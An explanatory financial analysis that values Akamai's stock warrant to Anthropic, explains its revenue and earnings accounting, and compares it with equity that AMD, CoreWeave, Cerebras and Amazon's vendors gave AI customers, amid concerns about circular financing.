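- S is the share price today.
- K is the exercise price.
- T is the number of years until the right expires.
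- r is the yearly interest rate on safe debt, compounded continuously.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility, which measures how widely the share's yearly returns vary. Technically, it is their standard deviation.
- N(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, falls below x.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

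The inputs for valuing Anthropic's warrant are a share price equal to the exercise price of $111.33, a term of seven years, an assumed volatility of 40% and an assumed interest rate of 4%.

- σ × √T = 0.40 × 2.6458 = 1.0583
- d₁ = [0 + (0.04 + 0.08) × 7] ÷ 1.0583 = 0.7937
- d₂ = 0.7937 − 1.0583 = −0.2646
- N(d₁) = 0.7863 and N(d₂) = 0.3957
- e^(−0.28) = 0.7558
- C = $87.54 − $33.29 = $54.25

The $87.54 is today's value of the share Anthropic would receive, counting only the outcomes in which it exercises the warrant. The $33.29 is today's value of what it would pay in those outcomes. The difference is $54.25 per share, or $420 million for 7,741,020 common shares. The first tranche is worth $168 million and each later tranche $84 million.

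The warrant is a cost to Akamai even though its exercise price equals the market price. It is worth almost half the price of the share because Anthropic gets two advantages over someone who buys the share today. Anthropic can pay seven years later, and at 4% interest, $111.33 due in seven years is worth $84.14 now, a saving of about $27. It can also decline to buy if the shares do badly, and that protection is worth about another $27.

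### How the assumptions change the value

Volatility is the hardest input to choose because it should reflect how much Akamai's share price will vary over the next seven years. Higher volatility makes the warrant more valuable, since Anthropic gains from large rises in the price and is protected from large falls.

| Volatility | Value per common share | Whole warrant | First tranche as a share of $11.6 billion | Each later tranche as a share of $3 billion |
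|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $45.50 | $352 million | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 40% | $54.25 | $420 million | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 50% | $62.57 | $484 million | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 60% | $70.26 | $544 million | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Akamai's shares moved more in 2026 than the 40% assumption implies. StockStory's *Akamai (AKAM) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026) counts 25 moves of more than 5% in the year to late September. If these were daily moves and followed a bell curve, they would imply volatility of about 48%. Kearing gives a one-year low of $76.75 and a high of $165.45, a range that a common rule converts into volatility of about 46%. Both estimates cover a single turbulent year in which Akamai announced contracts that were very large for its size. The shares may well be calmer over seven years, so 40% is a reasonable middle figure, but it may be too low if Akamai comes to depend heavily on a few AI customers.

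The interest rate matters less. A rate of 3% or 5% would change the value by only about $2.30 a share.

The warrant's value depends heavily on Akamai's share price. An Akamai executive sold shares at $105.63 on September 15, three days before the warrant's issue date, and another sold at $125.62 on September 25, the day after the announcement, according to Kearing (2026), in *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Shares Gap Down on Analyst Downgrade*. With the other inputs unchanged, the whole warrant was worth about $386 million at the first price and $509 million at the second, so news of Anthropic's own order probably added more than $100 million to the warrant's value. At the early November price of $83.09, the warrant was still worth roughly $255 million, or $33 a share, even though exercising it immediately would have gained nothing.

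### What the formula leaves out

The warrant is worth $420 million if Anthropic earns all of it, but 60% of it depends on orders that Anthropic has not placed. If Anthropic never places them, the warrant is worth $168 million, the value of the first tranche. If each later tranche had an even chance of vesting, independent of the share price, the warrant would be worth $294 million.

However, vesting is probably correlated with Akamai's share price. If demand for AI were booming, Anthropic would probably order more computing, which would tend to raise Akamai's share price. A high share price would also make the unearned tranches more attractive, giving Anthropic another reason to order. The later tranches are therefore most likely to vest when they are valuable, so multiplying their value by the probability of vesting gives too low a figure.

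The delay before vesting does not in itself reduce the warrant's value. When a share pays no dividends, the holder of a right to buy it should in theory wait until the last day to exercise, because exercising early means paying sooner and losing protection against a fall in the share price. Akamai has paid no dividends recently, so Anthropic loses little by being unable to exercise before late 2027, provided the tranche vests. If Akamai began paying dividends, waiting would cost Anthropic the dividends paid before it exercised, unless the warrant compensated it for them.

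The formula also treats the shares as already existing, whereas Akamai would issue new ones. Each new share would be sold for less than its market value, and Anthropic, as an owner of the enlarged company, would bear part of that loss itself. A standard correction multiplies the result by the existing shares divided by the existing and new shares together:

$54.25 × 143.6 million ÷ 151.3 million = about $51.50

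This brings the value of the whole warrant to just under $400 million. The correction suits a valuation at the issue date, before investors knew of the warrant. A later share price should already reflect the expected dilution, so applying the correction to it would count that dilution twice.

A possible clawback also lowers the value, but probably not by much, because Anthropic is most likely to miss payments when the warrant is worth little anyway. The restrictions on selling to competitors lower the value further.

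### The warrant as a discount

The first tranche is worth 1.4% of the $11.6 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay, so Akamai in effect gave a discount of that size. Each later tranche is a discount of 2.8% on the $3 billion order that earns it. These percentages compare a value in September 2026 with payments Anthropic will make over many years. If Anthropic pays in equal instalments for seven years from December 2027, the $11.6 billion is worth about $9.6 billion in September 2026 at 4% interest, and the discount rises to 1.7%. At 8%, a rate that allows for some risk that Anthropic won't pay, the discount is 2.1%.

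A discount of around 2% seems small next to the attention the warrant received. Akamai could have offered the equivalent in cash by lowering Anthropic's bills by about $24 million a year. That would have reduced Akamai's income from the first bill, whereas the warrant takes no cash from Akamai and would bring in $861.8 million if Anthropic exercised all of it. A price cut also has a known cost, while the warrant costs Akamai's shareholders nothing if the shares stay below $111.33 until 2033 and has no upper limit on its cost if they rise above that price.

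The discount on a future order will depend on Akamai's share price when Anthropic places it. Suppose Anthropic commits another $3 billion in September 2030, three years before the warrant expires. If Akamai's shares were then at $83.09, the warrant tranche Anthropic earned would be worth about $27 million, or 0.9% of the order. At $200, Anthropic could exercise the tranche immediately for a gain of $137 million, or 4.6% of the order. The warrant therefore gives Anthropic a stronger incentive to order more when Akamai's share price is higher.

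### How Akamai deducts the warrant from revenue

US accounting rules normally treat a company's payment to a customer as a reduction in price. If a shop sells a coffee machine for $100 and sends the buyer a $10 rebate, its revenue is $90. The accounting term for such a payment is "consideration payable to a customer", and it also covers shares and warrants. The main exception is a payment for something separate that the customer supplies, such as advertising. Akamai appears to receive nothing of that kind from Anthropic, so it should deduct the warrant's value from revenue rather than record it as a marketing expense.

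Under the rules, Akamai measures the warrant at its fair value on the grant date, when both sides understand its main terms. This was probably September 18, 2026, because the agreement of that date fixed the number of shares, the exercise price and the vesting thresholds. Later changes in the share price do not alter the deduction as long as Akamai classifies the warrant as equity and does not change its terms.

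Akamai still has to decide which share price to use. A valuation normally starts from the market price on the grant date, which may have been nearer $105 than the 30-day average of $111.33. The grant-date price did not yet reflect Anthropic's order. Under 2021 guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, companies that grant stock awards shortly before releasing good news should consider whether the market price needs adjusting. If Akamai adjusted the price upward, the fair value of the whole warrant could be closer to $509 million than to $386 million.

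Akamai then has to estimate how much of the warrant will vest. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, changed how this works in May 2025 through an amendment called ASU 2025-04. Before then, companies differed in how they treated an award that a customer earned by buying more. Some deducted it from revenue only once they thought the customer would probably reach the target. Others treated it as earned over time and could ignore the chance that the customer would fall short, so they could deduct shares that the customer might never earn.

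The amendment treats targets based on a customer's purchases or potential purchases as performance conditions, so a company deducts the award only when it expects the customer to reach the target. This wording should cover Anthropic's thresholds, which count commitments to buy. The amendment is mandatory for financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, so Akamai must apply it from January 2027, well before it expects to start serving the contract.

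Under these rules Akamai will probably deduct only the first tranche at first. Anthropic is likely to make its first payment if Akamai delivers, but Akamai's revenue outlook for 2028 includes none of the extra $9 billion in orders. The company would struggle to call those orders probable in its accounts while leaving them out of its forecasts. If an extra $3 billion later became probable, Akamai would deduct another $84 million, most naturally from the new order's revenue. It would use the tranche's 2026 value even if a share price of $200 had made the tranche worth far more.

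The first tranche vests before Akamai has earned most of the contract's revenue. Companies commonly record such an upfront payment as an asset, similar to a prepaid expense, and reduce the asset as they supply the service. If Akamai billed Anthropic $414 million in a quarter, it would deduct about $6 million and report $408 million of revenue. Over the whole contract, Anthropic would pay $11.6 billion and Akamai would report about $11.43 billion.

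The delay can be long. Cape Fear Advisors describes another seller that paid a customer $350 million and, nine months later, had still not recorded $349 million of it in its income statement. Two days after the announcement, the newsletter also noted that Akamai had disclosed no value for the warrant. A value would normally first appear in Akamai's quarterly report for the period to September 2026. No fair value from that report has been found, though Akamai may have included one. The $420 million is therefore an outside estimate.

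### Plug Power's negative revenue

Customer warrants can badly distort a company's accounts, as they did in 2020 at Plug Power, an American maker of hydrogen fuel cells for forklift trucks. In 2017 it had given Amazon and Walmart warrants that vested as they bought its products. Its shares rose roughly tenfold in 2020, which made Amazon's warrant extremely valuable. On the last day of that year Plug Power waived the warrant's remaining conditions, and so had to deduct about $400 million from revenue at once.

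Plug billed its customers about $337 million in 2020, less than the value of the stock it gave away, which it deducted from revenue. It therefore reported revenue of about minus $316 million for the fourth quarter and roughly minus $100 million for the year, although the customers had not returned the fuel cells or refused to pay.

Akamai is much less exposed than Plug was. It had revenue of $1.122 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Lincoln, so deducting the full $420 million in that quarter would still have left about $700 million. Akamai's exercise price is also fixed for every tranche, whereas Plug and Amazon did not set the price for Amazon's last block until November 2020, so the block's value remained unsettled while Plug's shares were rising.

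Akamai could still face a large deduction from revenue if it changed the terms. Suppose that in September 2029 its shares were trading at $200 and it waived the conditions on the three later tranches to keep Anthropic as a customer. If Akamai had until then considered those tranches unlikely to vest, the rules would require it to revalue them at the waiver date. At 40% volatility and a 4% interest rate, they would be worth about $534 million, more than twice their 2026 value of $252 million. Without a new order to spread the cost over, much of it might reduce revenue immediately.

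### The effect on earnings per share

The warrant affects Akamai's earnings per share in two ways. The deduction from revenue lowers profit, and issuing new shares spreads that profit over more shares. Basic earnings per share counts only outstanding shares, so the warrant doesn't add to the count until Anthropic exercises it.

Diluted earnings per share include some of the new shares earlier. Under what accountants call the treasury stock method, a company assumes that holders exercise their rights and that it spends the money buying back its own shares at the average market price. It adds only the difference to its share count. If the whole warrant had vested and Akamai's shares averaged $150, the calculation would run as follows:

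- Anthropic would pay $861.8 million for 7.74 million common shares.
- That money would buy back 5.75 million shares at $150.
- Akamai would add the remaining 2.0 million to its diluted count.

At an average share price of $111.33 or less, Akamai would add no shares to its share count for the warrant. It would also generally leave out any tranche whose conditions Anthropic had not yet met. The warrant therefore probably did not affect the share count in the third quarter of 2026, for which dpa-AFX reported a profit of $0.77 a share. Adding 2.0 million shares would have reduced that profit to $0.76 a share.

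If Anthropic exercised the whole warrant and held the Series B shares, those shares would be entitled to a proportionate part of the profit. Adding all 7.74 million common shares to the third-quarter count would lower earnings from $0.77 to $0.73 a share. But Akamai would also have $861.8 million more cash. At 4% interest and an assumed 20% tax rate, that cash would earn about $7 million a quarter after tax and lift earnings to about $0.78 a share. Earnings per share could therefore rise slightly even as existing shareholders lost value by selling stock to Anthropic below its market price, so the gap between $111.33 and the market price is a much better measure of their loss.

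### How Anthropic would record it

The warrant would normally reduce the computing costs in Anthropic's accounts. A customer that receives something of value from a supplier generally treats it as a discount on what it buys, just as the supplier treats it as a reduction in revenue. If Anthropic valued the first tranche at $168 million, it would record an asset of that amount and lower its computing costs by about $24 million a year over the contract.

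The two companies may value the warrant differently. US accounting rules are less specific about the customer's accounting, and Anthropic might measure each tranche when the tranche is earned instead of on the date Akamai granted it. Under that approach, if the first tranche vested in late 2027 with Akamai's shares at $83, Anthropic would record a much smaller reduction in its costs than Akamai recorded in its revenue.

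The two companies' accounts would diverge further after that. Anthropic would probably have to treat the vested warrant as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, because the shares it could obtain are easy to sell. It would then revalue the warrant every quarter and include the change in its profit. If Akamai's shares rose from $83.09 to $125.62, roughly the reverse of their fall in the autumn of 2026, the first tranche would gain about $102 million in value on the earlier assumptions. Anthropic would report that gain as profit, although it had sold nothing more to its customers, and Akamai's deduction would stay the same.

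## Other suppliers that gave equity to their customers

Several suppliers gave AI customers equity before Akamai did. From March 2025 to early 2026, the chip designer AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras each gave OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, either stock or the right to buy it. AMD made Meta the same offer. By then Amazon had been taking warrants from its vendors for about ten years. Akamai's warrant is more like the ones Amazon received than the ones AMD issued, because Anthropic has to pay about the September 2026 market price for its shares, while OpenAI and Meta would pay AMD one cent a share.

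### AMD and OpenAI

On October 5, 2025, AMD agreed to sell chips for AI data centres to OpenAI and issued it a warrant to buy up to 160 million common shares at $0.01 each. OpenAI would pay $1.6 million to exercise the whole warrant, for shares worth about $26 billion at AMD's price of about $165 before the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* puts the shares at almost a tenth of AMD's outstanding stock. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares, so with full exercise OpenAI would own 8.9% of the company after the new shares were issued.

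OpenAI has to meet three kinds of condition before it can have the shares, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025):

- **Purchases.** The first tranche vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the full 160 million shares require purchases of six gigawatts. Buyers of AI chips measure large orders by the electricity the chips draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Purchases by other companies on OpenAI's behalf also count.
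- **Share price.** AMD's stock must reach a series of targets, which rise to $600 for the last tranche.
- **Technical and commercial milestones.** OpenAI must meet these before it can exercise a tranche that has vested. AMD blacked them out in the public copy, along with the detailed vesting schedule.

OpenAI committed to buying only the first gigawatt. The rest of the warrant rewards orders that OpenAI may never place, much like the last three tranches of Akamai's.

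The two warrants differ sharply if the customer breaks its contract. If AMD ends the supply agreement for cause, OpenAI loses every share that has not vested and every vested share it cannot yet exercise. OpenAI automatically receives any shares that are both vested and exercisable, and the published text of AMD's warrant contains no clawback. Akamai, by contrast, can take back stock that Anthropic has already paid for.

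OpenAI would receive ordinary voting stock, so it might need antitrust clearance to exercise its AMD warrant. AMD and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI's lawyers conclude that an exercise requires clearance, both companies must make the necessary filings, and AMD's deadline for delivering the shares starts to run when that process ends. This supports the idea that Akamai and Anthropic chose non-voting stock at least partly to avoid such filings.

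AMD also uses a confidential list of names to restrict who may buy the shares from OpenAI. The restriction does not cover stock exchange sales in which OpenAI doesn't know the buyer, and it covers block trades only loosely. If Akamai's hidden competitor clause has a similar exception, Anthropic could sell its shares fairly freely.

In the United States, a company whose assets consist largely of other companies' securities may have to register as an investment company and follow rules written for funds. If OpenAI's lawyers see that risk, the AMD agreement allows OpenAI to pass the warrant or the shares to institutional investors or to its own shareholders, as long as they don't compete with AMD. At $600 per AMD share, OpenAI's holding would be worth $96 billion. Anthropic is much less likely to have this problem, because its whole Akamai stake would be worth about $1.5 billion even if Akamai's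 shares reached $200.

AMD planned to start delivering the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. By early December, no one had confirmed that OpenAI had earned any shares.

### AMD and Meta

AMD repeated the offer on February 23, 2026, when it issued Meta a warrant for another 160 million shares at one cent each. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows terms nearly identical to OpenAI's: a binding order for one gigawatt, full vesting at six gigawatts, share-price targets of up to $600, and further conditions before exercise. Meta has until February 2031 to exercise its warrant, four months longer than OpenAI. Meta's first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, while OpenAI's vests on delivery.

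Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's order from AMD could be worth up to $100 billion and that AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened. MarketBeat quotes AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, as expecting "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from Meta, with the first revenue in the second half of 2026. At $100 billion, the six-gigawatt order would be worth about $17 billion per gigawatt, which is consistent with Hu's estimate.

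If both customers earned all their shares, AMD would issue 320 million shares and the two would own 16.4% of the company. AMD's other shareholders would have little reason to complain about the last tranches, since their own shares would be worth $600 each by then. That price was no longer remote by June 2026. The data company Boardroom Alpha, which republishes AMD's filing, put AMD's market value at $850 billion, or roughly $520 a share, more than three times the price before the OpenAI deal.

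AMD said it issued Meta's warrant "to further align strategic interests", and OpenAI used the same phrase about its own warrant. The argument that a warrant aligns interests is stronger for these two than for Akamai's. If AMD's share price reached $600, Meta's AMD shares would be worth almost as much as its entire chip order, so Meta might care as much about AMD's success as about the price of a chip. Anthropic's possible gain is small compared with its computing bill.

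### CoreWeave and OpenAI

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's AI chips, gave OpenAI stock outright. CoreWeave (2025) announced on March 10, 2025 that OpenAI would buy up to $11.9 billion of computing and that CoreWeave would issue it $350 million of shares. OpenAI did not have to pay an exercise price or place later orders to receive them.

CoreWeave went public later that month at $40 a share. At that price, $350 million of stock would be 8.75 million shares, less than 2% of the company. CoreWeave's contract was almost the same size as Akamai's September contract with Anthropic, but the stock it gave its customer was worth 2.9% of the contract, about twice the estimated 1.4% for Akamai's first tranche.

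CoreWeave treated the stock it gave OpenAI as a discount. It expected up to $11.55 billion of revenue from the contract, exactly $350 million less than OpenAI had agreed to pay. CoreWeave is evidently also the unnamed seller in Cape Fear Advisors' example of how slowly such a payment reaches the income statement.

The contract runs to October 2030. In a filing quoted in the online collection *Primary documents*, CoreWeave warned investors that private customers such as OpenAI may carry a greater risk of insolvency. OpenAI later expanded the arrangement by up to $4 billion in May 2025 and up to $6.5 billion that September, for a total of about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave announced no further stock grant with either expansion, so it got the extra orders without the kind of incentive that Akamai has promised Anthropic.

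### Cerebras and OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, an AI chip maker, for more than $20 billion, with an option to expand to two gigawatts by 2030. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* reports that Cerebras issued OpenAI warrants for up to 33.4 million non-voting Class N shares.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, and will waive the interest if Cerebras repays the loan by delivering capacity. The loan helps Cerebras build what OpenAI has ordered. Akamai has not disclosed any such loan from Anthropic.

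Class N stock works much like Akamai's Series B. Most transfers turn it into ordinary Class A stock, according to *Description of Capital Stock*, a part of Cerebras's registration statement. Transfers to a company that the holder controls are an exception, so OpenAI couldn't gain votes by moving its shares to a partly owned subsidiary, though Anthropic might be able to. A holder may also notify Cerebras in writing that it wants the shares to stay in Class N after a transfer.

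Customer warrants reduced Cerebras's revenue by nearly 15% in the third quarter of 2026. The company reported $210.8 million after deducting $36.4 million for the warrants, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The equivalent deduction for Akamai's first tranche would be about 1.4% of what Anthropic pays.

Most of the $36.4 million probably relates to OpenAI. MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that Cerebras had signed a definitive agreement with Amazon's cloud division by June, but Cerebras (2026) did not expect the service to reach Amazon's customers until the first quarter of 2027. A warrant with an exercise price near the market price would rarely cost so much, so OpenAI's exercise price is probably very low.

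Cerebras went public in May 2026 at $185 a share. At that price, the 33.4 million shares OpenAI could earn were worth $6.2 billion, almost a third of its minimum order, although it may have to order more than the minimum to earn them all. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that its business would suffer if OpenAI's demand fell or if Cerebras failed to meet its obligations to OpenAI. Its dependence on OpenAI has since eased a little. The shares rose 17% in November after Cerebras reported its results and a deal with Microsoft (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

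### Amazon's warrants from its vendors

Amazon was getting warrants in return for its orders long before the AI boom. In 2016 the cargo airlines Air Transport Services Group and Atlas Air gave it warrants when it hired their planes. The Air Transport Services Group warrant let Amazon buy up to 19.9% of the company at $9.73 a share. In March 2021 Amazon exercised much of it, paying about $132 million for 13.6 million shares that were trading at more than twice the exercise price. Plug Power issued Amazon a warrant in 2017, and such warrants later made Plug Power's revenue negative.

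Amazon benefits, as Anthropic did, when a warrant's exercise price is set before the deal is announced, because an order from Amazon can transform a small supplier and raise its share price.

A recent example from AI hardware is Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas company that makes optical parts for sending data between data-centre machines. In March 2025 it gave Amazon a warrant to buy about 7.95 million new shares at $23.70 each. Once issued, those shares would make up roughly 14% of the company. About a sixth of the warrant vested immediately, and the rest vests as Amazon buys up to $4 billion of products over ten years.

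This arrangement is the most similar to Akamai's. Amazon earns most of the warrant by spending, and has to pay $188 million to exercise it in full. But Amazon's later shares depend on money it has paid, while Anthropic can earn its later tranches by signing an order.

### The arrangements side by side

The percentages in the table include the new shares in the company's total and count each warrant separately.

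| Supplier and customer | Contract | Equity on offer | Exercise price | What earns it | Votes | Clawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai, Anthropic | $11.6 billion, and up to $9 billion more | 7.74 million shares (5.1%) | $111.33 | First payment, then further commitments | None while Anthropic holds the shares | Yes, for unpaid bills |
| AMD, OpenAI | 1 gigawatt of chips, up to 6 | 160 million shares (8.9%) | $0.01 | Deliveries, purchases and a share price of up to $600 | Yes | None in the published text |
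| AMD, Meta | 1 gigawatt of chips, up to 6, worth up to $100 billion | 160 million shares (8.9%) | $0.01 | Shipments, purchases and a share price of up to $600 | Yes | None disclosed |
| CoreWeave, OpenAI | Up to $11.9 billion | $350 million of stock (under 2%) | None | Signing the contract | Probably | None known |
| Cerebras, OpenAI | Over $20 billion | 33.4 million shares | Probably very low | Unconfirmed | None while OpenAI holds the shares | None known |
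| Applied Optoelectronics, Amazon | Up to $4 billion | 7.95 million shares (about 14%) | $23.70 | One-sixth at signing, the rest with payments | Yes | None known |

### What a one-cent price gives away

A warrant at one cent gives the customer almost the full value of each share. Akamai's gives Anthropic only the rise above $111.33. Suppose Akamai had offered the same 7,741,020 common shares at one cent, and Anthropic had earned them all. Its gain from exercising at once would have been:

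| Akamai share price | Gain at an exercise price of $111.33 | Gain at an exercise price of $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $83.09 | $0 | $643 million |
| $111.33 | $0 | $862 million |
| $150 | $299 million | $1,161 million |
| $200 | $686 million | $1,548 million |

Above a share price of $111.33, the gap stays at $862 million, the amount Anthropic would have to pay Akamai. Below that price, the gap is the full value of the stock.

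Headline percentages are therefore a poor way to compare these deals. Under the earlier assumptions, Akamai's warrant was worth about $420 million when issued. Akamai could have given Anthropic the same value by letting it buy 3.8 million shares at one cent each. Those shares would be 2.6% of the company, about half the 5% that the actual warrant covers.

AMD's warrants also let the customer exercise without paying cash, by giving up enough shares to cover the price. The formula is:

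shares received = shares exercised × (market price − exercise price) ÷ market price

If OpenAI exercised its warrant for all 160 million shares when the stock was at $600, it would give up about 2,700 of them. If Akamai's warrant allowed the same method and Akamai's stock was at $150, Anthropic would give up 5.7 million of its 7.7 million shares.

The price targets take back some of AMD's generosity. OpenAI gets nothing from the last tranche if AMD's shares peak at $599, but receives stock worth $600 a share if they reach the target and it meets the other conditions. The Black–Scholes assumptions can also put a value on such a right. If one touch of $600 were enough, it would be worth today's share price multiplied by:

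P = N[(mT − b) ÷ (σ√T)] + e^(2mb ÷ σ²) × N[(−mT − b) ÷ (σ√T)]

b is ln(600 ÷ today's price), m is r + σ² ÷ 2, and the other symbols are defined as before. With a share price of $165, a five-year term, 50% volatility and 4% interest, P is 0.338 + 0.161, or about 0.50. A share in the last tranche was worth about $82 in October 2025, half the market price, provided OpenAI met its other conditions. At 40% volatility it was worth about $56.

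The target is more than three and a half times the share price, but OpenAI would receive a share worth $600 if AMD reached it, and even a 14% chance of $600 is worth $84. The earlier tranches have lower targets and were worth more.

So AMD's last tranche and Akamai's warrant each gave the customer roughly half the value of a share, but AMD offered far more stock per dollar of orders. Its shares were trading at just under $200 when it issued Meta's warrant, so the stock on offer was worth about $32 billion, nearly a third of an order worth up to $100 billion. If the price targets halved that value, Meta would still get a discount of about 16%, compared with around 2% from Akamai.

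AMD had reason to offer so much because it was trying to win customers from Nvidia, which dominated the market for AI chips. A large buyer that changes chip supplier has to adapt its software and risk using less familiar hardware. Akamai was selling CPU capacity, and buyers of that can switch suppliers more easily. Anthropic would therefore have needed less persuading, but it could also have found the capacity elsewhere more easily.

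### Which risks the triggers leave with the supplier

CoreWeave had the least protection because it agreed to issue the stock before OpenAI had paid for any computing. If OpenAI had defaulted a year later, it would apparently have kept the shares. The share price would probably have fallen on the news, but CoreWeave would still have given up part of the company for a contract it had lost.

AMD gives up no stock until it has delivered or shipped a gigawatt of chips. If a customer cancels before then, AMD keeps its stock but may already have reserved factory capacity and ordered memory. Once it has delivered the chips, AMD could owe shares before it has been paid for the last batch. This risk matters more with OpenAI than with Meta, which has a large and profitable advertising business. Cloud companies may buy some of the chips on OpenAI's behalf, in which case AMD depends on their ability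 to pay too.

The larger risk for AMD comes after the first gigawatt, because neither customer has to buy the other five. The warrants give them a reason to continue, but that reason weakens if AMD's share price falls far below the remaining targets, which is probably when AMD would want orders most. The share price could also reach the targets for reasons other than the customer's purchases. A general boom in AI stocks could lift it past $600 even if OpenAI's purchases had done little for AMD's profits.

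Tying equity to payment is safer for the supplier when the customer earns shares in step with its spending. Applied Optoelectronics gave Amazon a sixth of the warrant in advance, but the rest vests only as Amazon spends. Akamai's first tranche depends only on payment of the first bill. By then Akamai will have spent a large part of the $5.5 billion the contract requires, and withholding stock can't recover money spent on servers that Anthropic doesn't use.

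Akamai's last three tranches vest earlier still, when Anthropic promises to buy. Among these deals, only CoreWeave's outright grant is riskier for the supplier. Akamai hands over its equity first and may wait years for most of the money, which probably explains why it can claw the equity back. AMD has less need for a clawback because it will have supplied the chips before it hands over the shares.

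### Akamai's claim of a first

Akamai says this was its first cloud deal to include a warrant for a customer, according to Novaknown, which takes the statement from The Next Web. Nothing in Akamai's known disclosures contradicts it. The May contract with Anthropic had no warrant, and the other cloud deals Akamai announced in 2026 were much smaller. But Akamai might not have had to disclose a tiny warrant for an earlier customer, so the claim rests partly on the company's word.

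The claim is also narrow. Akamai had been in the cloud business only since 2022, and some of its customers were also shareholders long before that. In 1999, before it went public, it sold preferred stock to Apple, Cisco and Microsoft while making commercial agreements with them. Apple, which used Akamai's network to deliver QuickTime video, invested $12.5 million. Those companies bought their shares with cash at the start, whereas Anthropic must place orders to earn the right to buy most of its shares.

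## Suppliers that invest in AI developers, and the charge of circular financing

Akamai's warrant could make Anthropic a part-owner of one of its suppliers. In the AI industry, companies that sell chips or computing more often buy shares in the developers they sell to. Anthropic has raised money from its suppliers since 2023. When it held its initial public offering (IPO) on November 19, 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Critics call such arrangements circular financing because the money a supplier invests in a customer can return to the supplier as sales.

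### Amazon and Google

Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the IPO and Google about $33 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing capacity by April 2036 and Google about $121.3 billion by July 2033, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

The investors pay first, and Anthropic then buys from them over many years. Amazon made much of its early investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. At the IPO price of $83, $1 billion lent at the higher conversion price would have become stock worth $16.4 billion.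 Amazon still holds some unconverted notes, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%.

Anthropic receives some of the money only when it reaches a target. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and part of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies. The targets work somewhat like the thresholds in Akamai's warrant, except that Anthropic receives cash for reaching them.

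Anthropic keeps its suppliers from voting, much as Akamai does with Anthropic. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N holders as mainly "strategic business partners". The shares generally become voting stock when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

### Microsoft, Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom

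In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia's money returns to it less directly than Amazon's, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for the computing and Microsoft buys the chips from Nvidia. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft has probably grown since. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more, which would leave nearly $38 billion for Microsoft.

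Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC took the remaining $6 billion. Nvidia's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares, just under 1% of Anthropic.

Micron invested in Anthropic's Series H, a private funding round in May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) reports that the round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion. In June, Anthropic signed its agreement to buy memory and storage from Micron. Micron therefore gives Anthropic cash for shares and receives cash from it for components.

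Of Anthropic's arrangements, its main one with Broadcom comes closest to a supplier paying for its own sale. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom accepts notes from Anthropic instead of cash for that rent, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic repaid nothing, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years.

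### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia's support for OpenAI has changed form twice since September 2025. That month, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Critics objected at once, as Smith (2025) recounts in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*. Nvidia never invested the full sum, and instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.

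By July Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing a different kind of support. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, describes a proposed guarantee for a ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio and another $350 billion of financing for chips. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reports that Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio.

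The signed guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts and works out to about $25 billion per gigawatt, roughly the same as the July proposal. Nvidia thus reduced the capacity it would back but hardly changed how much it would risk on each gigawatt.

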